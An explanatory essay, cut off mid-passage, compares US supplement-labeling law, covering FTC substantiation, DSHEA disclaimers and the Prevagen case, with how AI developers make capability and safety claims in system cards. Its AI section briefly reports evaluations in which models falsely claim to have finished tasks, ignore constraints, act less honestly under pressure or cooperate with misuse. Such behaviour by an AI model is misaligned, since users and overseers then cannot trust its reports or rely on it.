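# Supplement-style rules for AI developers' claims: substantiation and disclaimers for safety and capability statements

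## What supplement makers and AI developers say about their products

Makers of dietary supplements and artificial intelligence (AI) systems write their own product descriptions, which few buyers can check. Since 1994, US law has allowed supplement makers to put structure/function claims on labels without prior approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A structure/function claim states that a product affects or maintains a normal structure or function of the body. The maker must have evidence for the claim and print a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated it. Federal law has no equivalent rule for AI developers' public claims about the abilities and safety of their systems.

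A bottle of fish oil might be labeled "supports heart health." In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) judges that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold for functionally replacing rare expert talent." CB stands for chemical and biological. A model reaches CB-2 when it could make up for the shortage of such experts, which Anthropic regards as the main obstacle to developing novel weapons.

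The fish oil buyer may well conclude that the capsules make a heart attack less likely, although the claim names no disease. A reader of the card may conclude that the model is no help to anyone who wants a biological weapon, although Anthropic did not write that. Anthropic had already placed the model at the lower CB-1 level, where a model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and it held its CB-2 judgment "with some uncertainty."

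The FDA does not approve structure/function claims in advance, according to its page *Structure/Function Claims*, so possibly nobody outside the fish oil company has looked at the company's evidence. Anthropic also did not need federal approval before publishing its statement. It ran most of its evaluations in-house, brought in external evaluators for some, and set the threshold itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to the company's policy.

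### The general law of deceptive claims

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which covers both supplements and AI products, forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The FTC (1983) gathered the meaning of "deceptive" from decided cases into a policy statement, written as a letter to a congressional committee. Two commissioners dissented. Deception has three elements. The seller must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead buyers. It must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, not just a careless one. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC need not show that the claim actually deceived anyone.

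An express claim states its meaning outright, while an implied claim is one that reasonable people take from the advertisement as a whole, including its pictures and the product's name. In their guidance on health products, FTC staff give the example of a hypothetical herbal supplement called "Cold Away." Its advertisement shows people sneezing and promises to boost the immune system and help maintain a healthy nose and throat in winter. The text never says that the product prevents colds, but the staff think consumers would probably understand it that way even without the name and the pictures, so the seller would need evidence that the product prevents colds. If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

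A seller is not responsible for every foolish misreading of a claim. The FTC's stock example is the customer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges it by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, so it reads a cure advertised to the terminally ill differently from a drug advertised to doctors. The CB-2 sentence is hard to judge this way because a customer who saw it in a news story might take it as a general assurance of safety, while a biosecurity specialist would not.

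Materiality is usually easy to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it does the same for claims that significantly involve health or safety. Materiality would therefore be mostly settled for a developer's safety claim, provided that the claim reached consumers. The FTC also noted that information about another agency's finding on a product may be material. This is relevant to disclaimers because the FTC is acknowledging that buyers can care whether a public body has reviewed a product.

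The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. It also generally does not pursue honest opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. An opinion becomes actionable when the speaker does not hold it, when it misrepresents its basis, or when the listener reasonably hears it as a statement of fact. Context can also turn puffery into a claim. One seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody would take the phrase literally. The FTC answered that, among the seller's other gross exaggerations, the phrase reinforced the message that this antenna was better than others.

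There is disagreement about where puffery ends in AI marketing. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI systems that suppress accuracy. From marketing lines such as "Meet your thinking partner", the FTC inferred an industry-wide implied promise that these systems aim for the best output possible. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, replied that such taglines are puffery, and that the FTC would need surveys or similar evidence for each company to show that consumers understand them as making that promise. He did not object to applying the ordinary law to express, falsifiable claims about what an AI product can do.

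For a tagline standing alone, the objection seems right, but launch pages mix taglines with claims that can be tested. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the page for the company's November 2026 models, has one heading that makes no specific promise, "A new standard for professional work," and another that a buyer could test, "Professional outputs that match industry standards." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for an earlier model, is a harder case. In the Hindi version, OpenAI calls the model the world's most intelligent and best aligned, "aligned" meaning roughly that a system acts as people intend. Test scores follow within a few lines, including 98% on a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Next to those scores, "most intelligent" reads more like a result than a boast, and the antenna seller's defense would be hard to use. "Best aligned" has no single agreed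 measure, but a buyer worried about safety could easily assume that someone had measured it.

### Evidence before the claim

A claim can violate Section 5 even if it is true. The FTC took this position in its 1972 *Pfizer* decision. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the case, reports that the agency warned that an advertiser who lacked a "reasonable basis" for a claim would break the law whether or not the product performed as advertised. The evidence a seller must hold when it makes a claim is called substantiation.

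In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) started from the premise that anyone who makes an objective claim about a product also implies that they have a reasonable basis for it. That implication matters to buyers, who would rely less on the claim if they knew the seller was guessing. A seller with no reasonable basis has therefore told them something false and material, which is deception under the ordinary three elements regardless of how the product later performs.

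If an advertisement uses words like "tests prove," the seller must have at least the level of support those words convey. Otherwise, the FTC decides how much evidence is enough by weighing the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and the amount that experts in the field consider reasonable. The agency took these factors largely from *Pfizer*, according to *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*, a history from BBB National Programs, which runs the advertising industry's self-regulation. For a statement about weapons, the factors conflict. The consequences of a false claim could be extremely severe, which is a reason to require a great deal of evidence, but the evidence is expensive and experts have not settled how much of it is reasonable.

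Advertisers must have evidence for a claim before they make it. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether a case is worth bringing, whether the earlier evidence was deficient, or how broad an order should be, but it will not let an advertiser justify a claim entirely with evidence gathered afterward. An AI developer that advertised a model as safe on Monday and ran its first safety tests on Friday would have violated the rule on Monday, even if the model passed the tests.

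The doctrine requires a seller to have evidence but does not require the seller to show it to anyone but the FTC. The FTC asks for it in nonpublic requests to individual companies, and said in 1984 that it would rarely publicize such investigations before they were complete. Someone who buys fish oil may therefore never see a study. A system card includes at least an account of the tests, which is more than a supplement label provides.

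FTC staff say that claims about health benefits or safety generally require "competent and reliable scientific evidence." This means that qualified people must have carried out and evaluated the tests objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate and reliable. The same standard can apply to technical claims, and the FTC has already brought cases over the accuracy of AI products. Methods can meet this standard only if a profession has agreed on them. Nutrition science has had a long time to do this, while the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities is only a few years old.

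### Advertising, labels and two agencies

The FTC and the FDA both regulate how supplements are marketed. By agreement, the FTC has primary responsibility for advertising and the FDA for labeling, which includes the package, its inserts and promotional material at the point of sale. FDA rules vary by type of claim, but FTC staff say that FTC law makes "no bright-line distinctions between categories of health-related products or ..." For any claim, the staff work out what consumers understand by it and then look at the evidence.

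The FDA's requirements for a supplement claim depend on the type of claim. A structure/function claim, such as the FDA's own example "Calcium builds strong bones," must carry a disclaimer, and the company must notify the FDA of it. A health claim links a nutrient to a lower risk of a disease and needs the FDA's authorization before use. A disease claim states or implies that the product diagnoses, treats, cures or prevents a disease, and it legally makes the product a drug. The FTC does not require notification, but both agencies require evidence before a claim is made.

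At the federal level, only the FTC's half of this arrangement applies to AI developers. No agency divides their statements into classes with different legal consequences. Applying the supplement rule to AI developers would require defining those classes first.

### Four kinds of statement from AI developers

One way to begin is to ask what would count as evidence for a given statement. On that basis AI developers make four kinds.

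A capability claim describes what a system can do or how accurate it is, and is the closest thing in AI to an ordinary product claim. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for its November models, Anthropic reported that the models had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means writing it in a form that a computer can check. Capability claims are common in launch pages and other advertising, which customers read, and they appear in more detail in system cards.

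A behavior claim describes how a system acts when people use it. In the September card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or to report falsely that it has finished a task. Anthropic also admitted in the card that the model is less honest under pressure than recent ones. Supplement labels rarely include such admissions. Behavior claims appear mainly in system cards, but also in product announcements. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it told customers in the announcement that the level of misaligned behavior, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, "was low," and referred them to the system card for the full assessment.

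Risk claims concern whether a dangerous ability, or the risk that remains after safeguards, crosses a threshold. OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Sol below the "High" level for AI self-improvement and the larger GPT-6.2 Astra at that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Ratings like these appear in system cards and separate risk reports, and the press repeats them. Their meaning comes from the developer's safety framework, a published policy that defines the thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and the company relied on that framework's definition of a "Critical" level when it explained Astra's cybersecurity abilities to the public before release.

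Of the claims AI developers make, those about risk are the least like claims on a supplement label. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a close reading of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the new model had not reached CB-2 but complained that he could not tell what higher result would have triggered it. If a practiced reader cannot say what would make a claim false, it starts to look like an opinion. Section 5 can still apply to an opinion that misrepresents its basis, but the FTC would have a harder case against such a claim than against a false accuracy figure.

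A process claim describes what the developer did, such as testing the model before release or bringing in outside evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes external evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. Developers promise such steps in their frameworks and report them in system cards. Anyone with access to the company's records could verify process claims fairly easily, but taken literally, the claims tell the reader very little about the product. They reassure readers mostly by implication, since few people who read that a company tested its model for safety will suppose that the model failed.

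Safety claims are mainly claims about behavior and risk. They state that a system lacks a dangerous ability, behaves acceptably or has adequate safeguards. Developers usually publish them in a system card, a format that grew out of the model card, a short description of a single model that researchers proposed in 2018. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that a system card covers the wider product around the model, including its guardrails and known weaknesses. The paper found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published such cards, that Microsoft and Google used their own formats, and that the lack of a common standard made products hard to compare. Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long. Its likely readers are researchers, journalists and the staff who decide whether a business should adopt the model, while ordinary customers are more likely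 to see the launch page.

FTC staff define advertising for health products broadly enough to include websites, press releases and media interviews, so a launch page would plainly qualify under that definition. A developer could argue that a system card is technical reporting rather than advertising. That argument is weaker if the launch page refers customers to the card for proof, though the FTC might then have to judge the card by what a fairly expert reader would understand. Any of the four kinds may also appear in filings to investors, which are judged mainly under securities law.

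The supplement rule requires companies both to hold evidence for their claims and to print a disclaimer, but a rule for AI could impose either duty without the other. Even if a developer has excellent tests, readers might think that a public body had confirmed the results. A disclaimer could correct that impression, but it can't make up for poor tests. The FTC warned in 1983 that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. Its staff give the example of an app sold as an acne treatment with a note that it was "for entertainment purposes only." They consider the note worthless because it contradicts the claim. One question is whether AI developers should have to hold evidence for their safety and capability claims, beyond what Section 5 already demands of their advertising. Another is whether they should have to print, next to those claims, that no government agency has evaluated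 them.

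## The rule for supplement labels

Congress required supplement makers to have evidence for their claims and to include a disclaimer when it passed the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA). Ten years earlier, health claims for a breakfast cereal had disrupted the FDA's policy on such statements.

### How the rule arose

Until 1984 the FDA treated a label statement that a food lowered the risk of a disease as a drug claim, so the seller would have needed clinical trials and FDA approval. That year Kellogg marketed a high-fiber cereal with the claim that fiber helped reduce the risk of several cancers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Kellogg had endorsements for the claim from the National Cancer Institute and the FTC, and the FDA allowed it. The FDA then proposed rules to allow such claims more generally, and Congress responded with the Nutrition Labeling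 and Education Act of 1990. Under that act, a food label could link a nutrient to a disease only if the FDA had issued a regulation authorizing the claim. Congress let the FDA choose the standard for supplements, and the FDA later chose the same one.

Before DSHEA, a claim about the normal workings of the body could also make a supplement a drug. The legal definition of a drug covers products that sellers intend to treat or prevent disease, as well as products other than food that they intend to change the body's structure or the way it works. In the preamble to its *Regulations on Statements Made for Dietary Supplements* (2000), the FDA explained that a supplement maker could rely on the exception for food if the claimed effect came from a food attribute such as nutritive value. Claiming that calcium helps the bones was therefore fairly safe, but a company selling an herb to sharpen attention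 risked having it treated as an unapproved drug.

DSHEA removed that risk. A supplement is no longer a drug "solely because" its label carries a truthful structure/function claim that meets the act's conditions. Congress left the disease part of the definition alone, so a supplement sold to treat or prevent a disease is still a drug. The FDA said it kept disease claims under review because people might treat themselves for a serious illness without a diagnosis, give up a treatment that works, or feel protected against cancer and skip their regular screening. Skipping screening would leave the buyer worse off even if the supplement itself were harmless.

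### Drug claims, health claims and structure/function claims

The evidence a company needs depends heavily on which kind of claim it makes. The table uses calcium as the example.

| | Drug claim | Authorized health claim | Structure/function claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Treats osteoporosis" | "May reduce the risk of osteoporosis" | "Builds stronger bones" |
| Evidence | Substantial evidence, including clinical trials, that the product is safe and effective | Significant agreement among qualified experts, based on all the public evidence | Substantiation that the statement is truthful and not misleading |
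| Timing | FDA approval before sale | FDA authorization before the claim appears | Evidence before the claim appears; notice to the FDA up to 30 days after marketing begins |
| Reviewer of the evidence | FDA | FDA | Nobody outside the company in advance |

A calcium seller can choose between the claims in the last two columns. The Congressional Research Service notes that a manufacturer may prefer "builds stronger bones" because its evidence would not support the osteoporosis claim, or because it does not want to wait for the FDA. The Service counts only twelve authorized health claims, such as those linking folate to neural tube defects and sodium to hypertension. Courts have also forced the FDA to tolerate some "qualified" health claims with weaker support. Ordinary foods such as milk may carry structure/function claims like "builds stronger bones" too, but unlike supplements, they need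 neither the disclaimer nor the notice.

The line between a drug claim and a health claim is also less clear than it looks in the table, because both concern disease and their statutory definitions overlap. The FDA treats a claim about reducing the risk of a disease as a health claim, and a claim about curing or treating an existing disease as a drug claim. Sellers of saw palmetto extract challenged this in *Whitaker v. Thompson* after the FDA refused their claim that the extract could improve urinary symptoms in men with a mildly enlarged prostate. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. found the law ambiguous and deferred to the FDA's reading because it was reasonable. The Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference, so a new challenger could ask a court to decide the question for itself.

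### The conditions in section 403(r)(6)

DSHEA placed the rule in section 403(r)(6) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers structure/function claims, claims of general well-being, and claims about classic deficiency diseases such as scurvy. All of these claims must meet the same conditions, and a label that makes a deficiency-disease claim must also disclose how common the disease is in the United States.

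**Substantiation.** As with advertising, a company must have evidence for a statement before making it. Congress did not define "substantiation" in DSHEA, and the FDA found no definition in the legislative history. The FDA explains the term in guidance that does not bind companies or the agency.

The required disclaimer reads, "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration ..." According to the FDA's *Dietary Supplement Labeling Guide* (2005), companies may not change this wording except to make it plural when it covers several claims. They must print it in bold type at least one-sixteenth of an inch high, either right beside the claim or in a box linked to the claim by a symbol such as an asterisk.

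The regulation also requires the disclaimer on every label panel that carries a claim. In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), the FDA admitted that it had "rarely, if ever" enforced this requirement, and said it would stop enforcing it and probably propose its repeal. Labels must still carry the disclaimer and link it to each claim. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the supplement industry's leading trade association, has since asked the FDA to act faster by issuing a direct final rule confirming that one boxed disclaimer per label is enough (*CRN Files Citizen Petition Urging FDA to Clarify DSHEA Disclaimer Placement*, 2026).

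The company must notify the FDA no later than 30 days after it first markets the product with the claim. The FDA's *Notifications for Structure/Function and Related Claims in Dietary Supplement Labeling* lists what the notice must contain: the company's name and address, the text of the claim, the names of the ingredient and the product, and a signature. The signer certifies that the notice is accurate and that the company has substantiation for the claim.

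The FDA posts the notices in public dockets, where anyone can read the claim, but the company keeps the studies. A researcher who doubted the claim would find only a signed assurance that evidence exists.

The FDA generally takes up to a month to review a notice, so a claim can be in shops for about two months before the agency finishes reviewing its wording. If the FDA objects, it usually sends a "courtesy letter," which the company need not answer. Its examples of reasons to object are that the claim suggests an effect on disease, the product is not a dietary supplement, or the ingredient is not a dietary ingredient. None of these concerns the strength of the evidence, which the FDA has not seen. If the agency has no objection, it generally sends nothing, and it cautions companies not to take its silence as a finding that the product complies with the law.

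**No disease claim.** The statement may not claim to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a specific disease or class of diseases. "Cures arthritis" clearly breaks this condition, but most of the hard cases involve claims that only imply a disease.

### Where a disease claim begins

The FDA proposed tests for implied disease claims in 1998 and received more than 235,000 submissions, many of them form letters. Almost all comments from industry and individuals objected to at least part of the proposal, while most health professionals' groups supported it or wanted it stricter. After a public meeting, the FDA published the final rule in January 2000. The tests are in a federal regulation, 21 CFR 101.93(g).

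The regulation defines a disease as damage to a part of the body that stops that part from working properly, or a state of health, such as hypertension, that leads to such a failure. The FDA had wanted a new definition but went back to an older one after objections. The regulation also lists ten criteria to help decide whether a claim implies an effect on a disease. A 2002 FDA guide for small businesses illustrates them with sample phrases, some of which differ by only a word or two.

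| Structure/function claim | Disease claim | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| "Maintain cholesterol levels that are already in the normal range" | "Reduces cholesterol" | Lowering cholesterol is closely associated with treating heart disease |
| "Supports the immune system" | "Supports the body's antiviral capabilities" | The immune system does more than fight disease |
| A claim about mild memory loss associated with aging | A claim about senile dementia | Mild memory loss is common in old age and does not cause serious harm |
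| A claim about noncystic acne | A claim about cystic acne | Cystic acne can cause lasting harm without treatment |
| "Diuretic that relieves temporary water-weight gain" | "Diuretic," with no further context | Doctors also use diuretics to treat disease |
| "A good diet promotes good health and prevents the onset of disease" | "Promotes good health and prevents the onset of disease" | The missing subject makes the product responsible for the effect |

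The memory and acne examples come from a criterion on natural states such as aging, adolescence and pregnancy. A condition associated with one of these states counts as a disease if it affects fewer than half of the people in that state, or if it can cause significant or permanent harm without effective treatment. The stricter 1998 proposal would have counted any condition that consumers or health professionals recognized as abnormal, and many commenters complained that this included hot flashes and premenstrual syndrome.

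Verbs such as "support" and "maintain" can form part of a disease claim if the context, which includes everything on the label, points to a disease. A product called "CircuCure" makes a disease claim through its name. A drawing may show a healthy organ but not diseased tissue. A company may cite a study with a disease in its title in a balanced bibliography, but printing the same citation on the bottle makes a disease claim. Presenting a supplement as a substitute for a drug that treats disease, or as a way to boost one, is also a disease claim. The last criterion covers any other suggestion of an effect on disease.

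The FDA conceded in the guide that it may not always be possible to draw a bright line. A more serious weakness is that the line depends on what a claim means, not on the evidence for it. A company with one poor study of its herb can't print "supports the body's antiviral capabilities," but it may try "supports the immune system" on the strength of the same study. In flu season, a buyer might well read the two phrases the same way. The FTC would ask what the buyer understood, as its staff did with the imaginary "Cold Away," so wording that meets the FDA's criteria could still be an unsupported disease claim in an advertisement. The FDA noted in 2000 that a claim that meets the criteria is not necessarily true of any particular product.

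### Four questions about the evidence

The FDA borrowed the FTC's standard of competent and reliable scientific evidence. Its *Substantiation for Dietary Supplement Claims Made Under Section 403(r) (6)* (2009) recommends that companies consider what the claim means, how the evidence relates to it, how good the evidence is, and what the whole body of research shows, and it includes 21 worked examples. The Congressional Research Service has written that the FDA has never set out a standard for the type and quality of evidence behind these claims. That seems too harsh given the examples, though the FDA doesn't require a minimum number or a particular type of studies.

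A company must first work out what its label means, because it cannot choose the right study until it knows what it has promised. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a label states that an amino acid is the chemical precursor of nitric oxide, that cells in the blood vessels produce nitric oxide, and that nitric oxide helps maintain blood vessel tone. Each statement may be well supported, but together they imply that taking the product will affect blood vessel tone, so the company needs evidence that it does at the dose in the bottle. Similarly, "Recommended by Scientists" suggests a consensus, so the opinion of one scientist or a small group would probably not be enough to support it.

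The evidence must then match the claim. In the FDA's clearest example, a company advertises that its supplement "promotes weight loss." Its evidence is a randomized, placebo-controlled trial in which its botanical extract slightly raised people's metabolism over 24 hours. The trial didn't measure weight loss, and no research shows that such a brief rise leads to it, so the claim is probably unsubstantiated even if the trial was excellent.

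Evidence can also fail to support a claim because the people studied differ from the people the product is for. If a company markets a product to parents as improving school-aged children's memory, the FDA thinks that several high-quality studies of the ingredient in elderly people with diagnosed memory problems would probably not support the claim. It has the same doubt about a foreign trial of a mineral supplement whose subjects began with low levels of the mineral, since most Americans do not have that deficiency and might not benefit.

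The evidence may also concern a different product. Studies of an ingredient in ordinary food do not show what it does in a capsule, because other nutrients in the food may have caused the effect, or the food may have replaced something worse in the diet. The FDA points out that some nutrients that looked beneficial in studies of food turned out to be useless or harmful as supplements. Evidence that a substance works when rubbed on the skin likewise does not support claims about a pill. An AI developer that tested one version of a model and sold another would similarly have to explain why the results apply to the version it sold.

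A company does not always have to test its own product. In another example, a company sells iron to women who have become anemic through heavy menstrual bleeding. It has reviewed the research on how well people, including women like its customers, absorb this type of iron, and has set the dose accordingly. The FDA considers that probably sufficient. A multivitamin maker that claims only that its product provides vitamins needed for good health probably does not need a trial either, unless it says that its formula is better than others.

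On quality, the FDA wants evidence mainly from human studies, and it calls the randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial the "gold" standard. In such a trial, subjects are randomly given the product or a dummy, and neither they nor the researchers know who got which. Animal and laboratory studies are useful background but are not enough alone. In one example, a company has shown in laboratory tests that its enzymes digest protein and fat, but the FDA would probably still want some evidence that they do so inside a person. Testimonials are generally not adequate evidence because a customer who feels better may have improved anyway. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal gives some assurance, but the FDA neither requires it nor treats it as proof.

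Under the question about totality, a company can't rely only on its best result. Suppose one trial finds that an herb relieves leg cramps at night, but several others of equal quality find no benefit. The FDA would probably reject the claim unless there was a plausible explanation for the difference. Now suppose earlier studies of an ingredient in an athletic endurance product conflict. The company runs a six-month trial comparing five products and finds that only the three with the most of the ingredient work. This explains why some of the earlier studies found no benefit, so the claim would probably stand.

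The FDA estimated that the paperwork for each claim, including searching for and gathering data, would take a company between 44 and 120 hours. That is enough time to collect and read studies but not to run one, so the FDA apparently expected companies to rely on existing research for many claims.

### Does the FTC require randomized trials?

In December 2022 the FTC replaced its 1998 advertising guide for supplements with one for all health products. The 1998 guide called well-controlled human studies the most reliable evidence but set "no fixed formula" for the number or type of studies. Under the new guide, evidence of health benefits will generally "need to be in the form of randomized, controlled human clinical testing." Animal and laboratory studies can no longer support a claim unless human trials confirm them, as the law firm King & Spalding noted in *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements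 Anymore*.

Lawyers disagree about whether the FTC's new guide accepts evidence other than randomized trials. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* reads it as accepting only those trials. Manatt's *A New Year and New Guidance From FTC on ‘Health Products’ Advertising* points to "limited cases" in which good epidemiological evidence, drawn from observing populations, may be enough. According to McDermott's *After Almost 25 Years, FTC Issues New Health Products Compliance Guidance*, the FTC also still weighs much the same factors as in 1984, including whether testing the claim is feasible. Kelley Drye's reading is therefore too strong, but the exceptions won't help most sellers of capsules, because they can usually give some people the capsule and others a placebo.

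In its 2023 *Petition to Clarify Certain Aspects of Health Products Compliance Guidance*, the Council for Responsible Nutrition asked the FTC to confirm that it had not created a fixed requirement for randomized trials. The petition's best example is vitamin B12. In 1926, a study without a control group found that a diet that included liver reversed pernicious anemia in 45 patients. In 1948, researchers isolated B12 as the substance responsible, and laboratory work later showed how it acts on nerves and energy metabolism. The claim "Vitamin B12 supports the nervous system" rests on this research, not on randomized trials. The example shows that requiring such trials for every claim would be foolish, but it involves a large effect in people with a serious deficiency, where a control group adds less. A claim such as "improves focus" usually concerns a small effect in healthy people, which a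 placebo could easily produce.

The trade association also cites congressional intent. A 1994 Senate report explained that even authorized health claims did not have to rest on clinical trials, so it would be odd to require trials for the lesser structure/function claims. This argument has some merit, but the FDA examines the evidence for a health claim before anyone can use it. Structure/function claims get no such review, and flexible standards are riskier when the company alone applies them. In addition, DSHEA governs labels, and the FTC was interpreting a different statute.

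In *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules*, the law firm Keller and Heckman argues that the courts did not apply a general rule in the eight cases the FTC cites to support its position. In each case, the firm says, the court listened to experts on what that particular claim needed. Half of the cases involved claims to treat diseases such as cancer. The others included a drink sold as a substitute for gastric bypass surgery and a product sold to reverse gray hair. In 2015, the government challenged Bayer's claim that a probiotic helped to defend against occasional constipation, diarrhea, gas and bloating. The government's expert wanted a randomized trial of the full product, but two experts for Bayer considered the existing studies adequate, and the court agreed with Bayer.

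The firm represents the industry's side, but it argues persuasively that the standard depends on what experts in a field accept, which can differ from claim to claim. It also reported in June 2026 that the FTC had not yet based an enforcement action on the 2022 guide. For now, the guide is a strong warning about what FTC staff expect, and companies that ignore it take the risk of relying on their own experts.

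The advertising industry's own tribunals have gone further. Niagen Bioscience sells a supplement that raises levels of NAD+, a molecule that cells use to produce energy, and advertised that it "supports cellular energy." The National Advertising Division, which hears complaints about advertisements, accepted that the ingredient could raise NAD+ under certain tested conditions. But the division found that a change in a biomarker did not establish the broader benefits consumers would expect, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An appeal panel upheld the decision in May 2026. According to BBB National Programs, the panel held that the evidence a company needs depends on the message consumers receive, even if the company regards its statement as a structure/function claim.

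Keller and Heckman treats this decision as proof that a trial requirement is spreading, because the panel wrote that the FTC requires randomized trials for most health-benefit claims. But Niagen already had trials, and the company complained in NutraIngredients' *NARB decision tests limits of structure function claims in NAD category* (2026) that the panel had rejected ten placebo-controlled human trials and would discourage others from paying for such research. The main problem with the health-benefit claims was that they went beyond what the trials had measured, as in the FDA's weight-loss example.

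### What a reader learns from the disclaimer

The disclaimer's first sentence states that the FDA has not evaluated the statement on the label. This corrects buyers who may assume that a government agency has checked a health statement on a bottle. But it doesn't state whether anyone else has checked it, or that the law requires the company to hold evidence. The sentence also stays the same after the FDA has read the company's notice and decided not to object, because the agency has reviewed only the wording, not whether the claim is true.

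The second sentence states what the product is intended for, to distinguish the supplement legally from a drug. There may be good research on whether the product affects a disease, or none at all, but a buyer could take the sentence to mean that it has no effect on any disease. The sentence also does little to clarify the claim itself. Someone who reads "supports heart health" and then reads that the product is not intended to prevent disease has to work out what benefit is still being promised.

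Neither sentence indicates how good the evidence is. Because companies may not change the wording, a calcium tablet with decades of research behind it carries the same disclaimer as an herb with one small study. The disclaimers on qualified health claims are more informative. For green tea and cancer, for example, the FDA's wording is "very little scientific evidence for this claim."

A company can't use a disclaimer to avoid having to substantiate its claims either. The FDA's 2009 guidance describes a hypothetical label that claims a product promotes the structure and function of the skeleton, then states that no evidence supports this. The FDA considers that label misleading despite the admission, because a company may not make the claim without evidence.

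## How the supplement rule has worked in practice

For a report published in 2012, federal investigators asked more than a hundred supplement companies for the evidence behind their claims. In 2024, a jury in New York heard experts argue over one company's memory study. Researchers have also counted the claims on labels and tested whether people take notice of the disclaimer.

### The evidence files

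The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, reviews how well the department's programs work. For its report *Dietary Supplements* (2012), the office bought 127 weight-loss and immune-support products, 67 from shops in five large cities and 60 online. Each product carried at least one structure/function claim, for a total of 378. The office then asked the manufacturers for their evidence. It dropped eight products because their makers were abroad or could not be reached, leaving 119.

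The manufacturers were not required to respond, but those of 72 products did, sending 1,624 documents. About a third (557) were human studies. Just over half were what the FDA considers background, such as animal studies and review articles. The remaining tenth, which fit none of the FDA's categories of evidence, included press releases, advertisements, links to Wikipedia and, from one company, a 30-year-old handwritten college term paper.

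The makers of 55 of the 119 products sent the staff at least one human study, and the makers of another 17 sent nothing better than background material. The staff received nothing for the other 47. Those companies may have had no evidence or may have seen no reason to cooperate.

None of the 557 human studies met all four of the FDA's recommendations, which concern the meaning of the claim, the relevance of the evidence, its quality and the whole body of research. Only 2% tested the actual product, and 85% were not randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials with parallel groups. About half used people unlike the product's likely buyers. The studies were also small, with a median of 27 participants for weight loss and 40 for immune support.

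The finding that no study met all four recommendations sounds worse than it is. One of the four concerns the whole body of research, which no single study can represent, so it makes sense only for a company's file as a whole. The reviewers also marked down research on an ingredient unless they could confirm that the product contained the same form and dose, which many labels did not give, although the FDA accepts some ingredient research, as in its example of the iron supplement. The staff did not decide whether any claim was adequately supported, because that would have required a full scientific review.

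The companies' selection of studies is harder to excuse. They had apparently collected the favorable studies and left out the rest. Only 20 of the 557 studies contradicted the claims they were meant to support, although staff at the National Institutes of Health told the reviewers that a large body of research contradicts existing structure/function claims.

Companies also broke parts of the rule that they could have followed without any scientific evidence. Nine of the 127 products lacked the disclaimer, and 26 made disease claims. One label promised "a cure for every ailment." The FDA could find notices for only 21 of the products. It kept its copies as scans that nobody could search by keyword and as paper files in date order. Of the 21 notices, 11 contained claims that did not match the label, and only 12 included the required assurance that the company had substantiation. Companies may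 have sent other notices that the FDA could not find.

The Natural Products Association, a trade group, objected that the investigators had looked at 127 products out of an estimated 29,000, according to Nutraceuticals World's *Structure/Function Claims Fail to Meet Federal Requirements* (2012). The sampling method is a stronger objection than the sample size. The investigators could not draw a random sample because nobody had a complete list of supplements, and they covered only two kinds of product, both from fast-growing parts of the market. Their findings therefore should not be generalized to the industry, and they did not do so. However, they did not select labels for looking suspicious. In *CRN Responds to Dietary Supplement Reports from Health and Human Services*, the Council for Responsible Nutrition's president, Steve Mister, said that most companies met their obligations, but criticized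 those that did not and the FDA's "apparent lack of enforcement against problems that are easily visible and clearly illegal."

### The Prevagen case

The inspector general could only ask for evidence. When the FTC and the New York attorney general sued Quincy Bioscience, the maker of the memory supplement Prevagen, the company had to defend its evidence in court.

Prevagen contains apoaequorin, a synthetic version of a jellyfish protein. Its maker, Quincy, told consumers that a large, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial had shown statistically significant improvements in word recall, executive function and short-term memory. The trial tested Prevagen itself, which made it better support than most of the inspector general's files contained.

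*Madison Memory Study* (2016), Quincy Bioscience's own summary of its trial, describes a reasonable design. The trial enrolled 218 adults aged 40 to 91 with memory concerns, and 211 completed it. Quincy randomly assigned participants, in a three-to-two ratio, to a daily capsule with 10 milligrams of apoaequorin or a matching capsule of white rice flour. They took nine computerized tests on five occasions over 90 days. The main measure was the change in their scores between the first day and the last.

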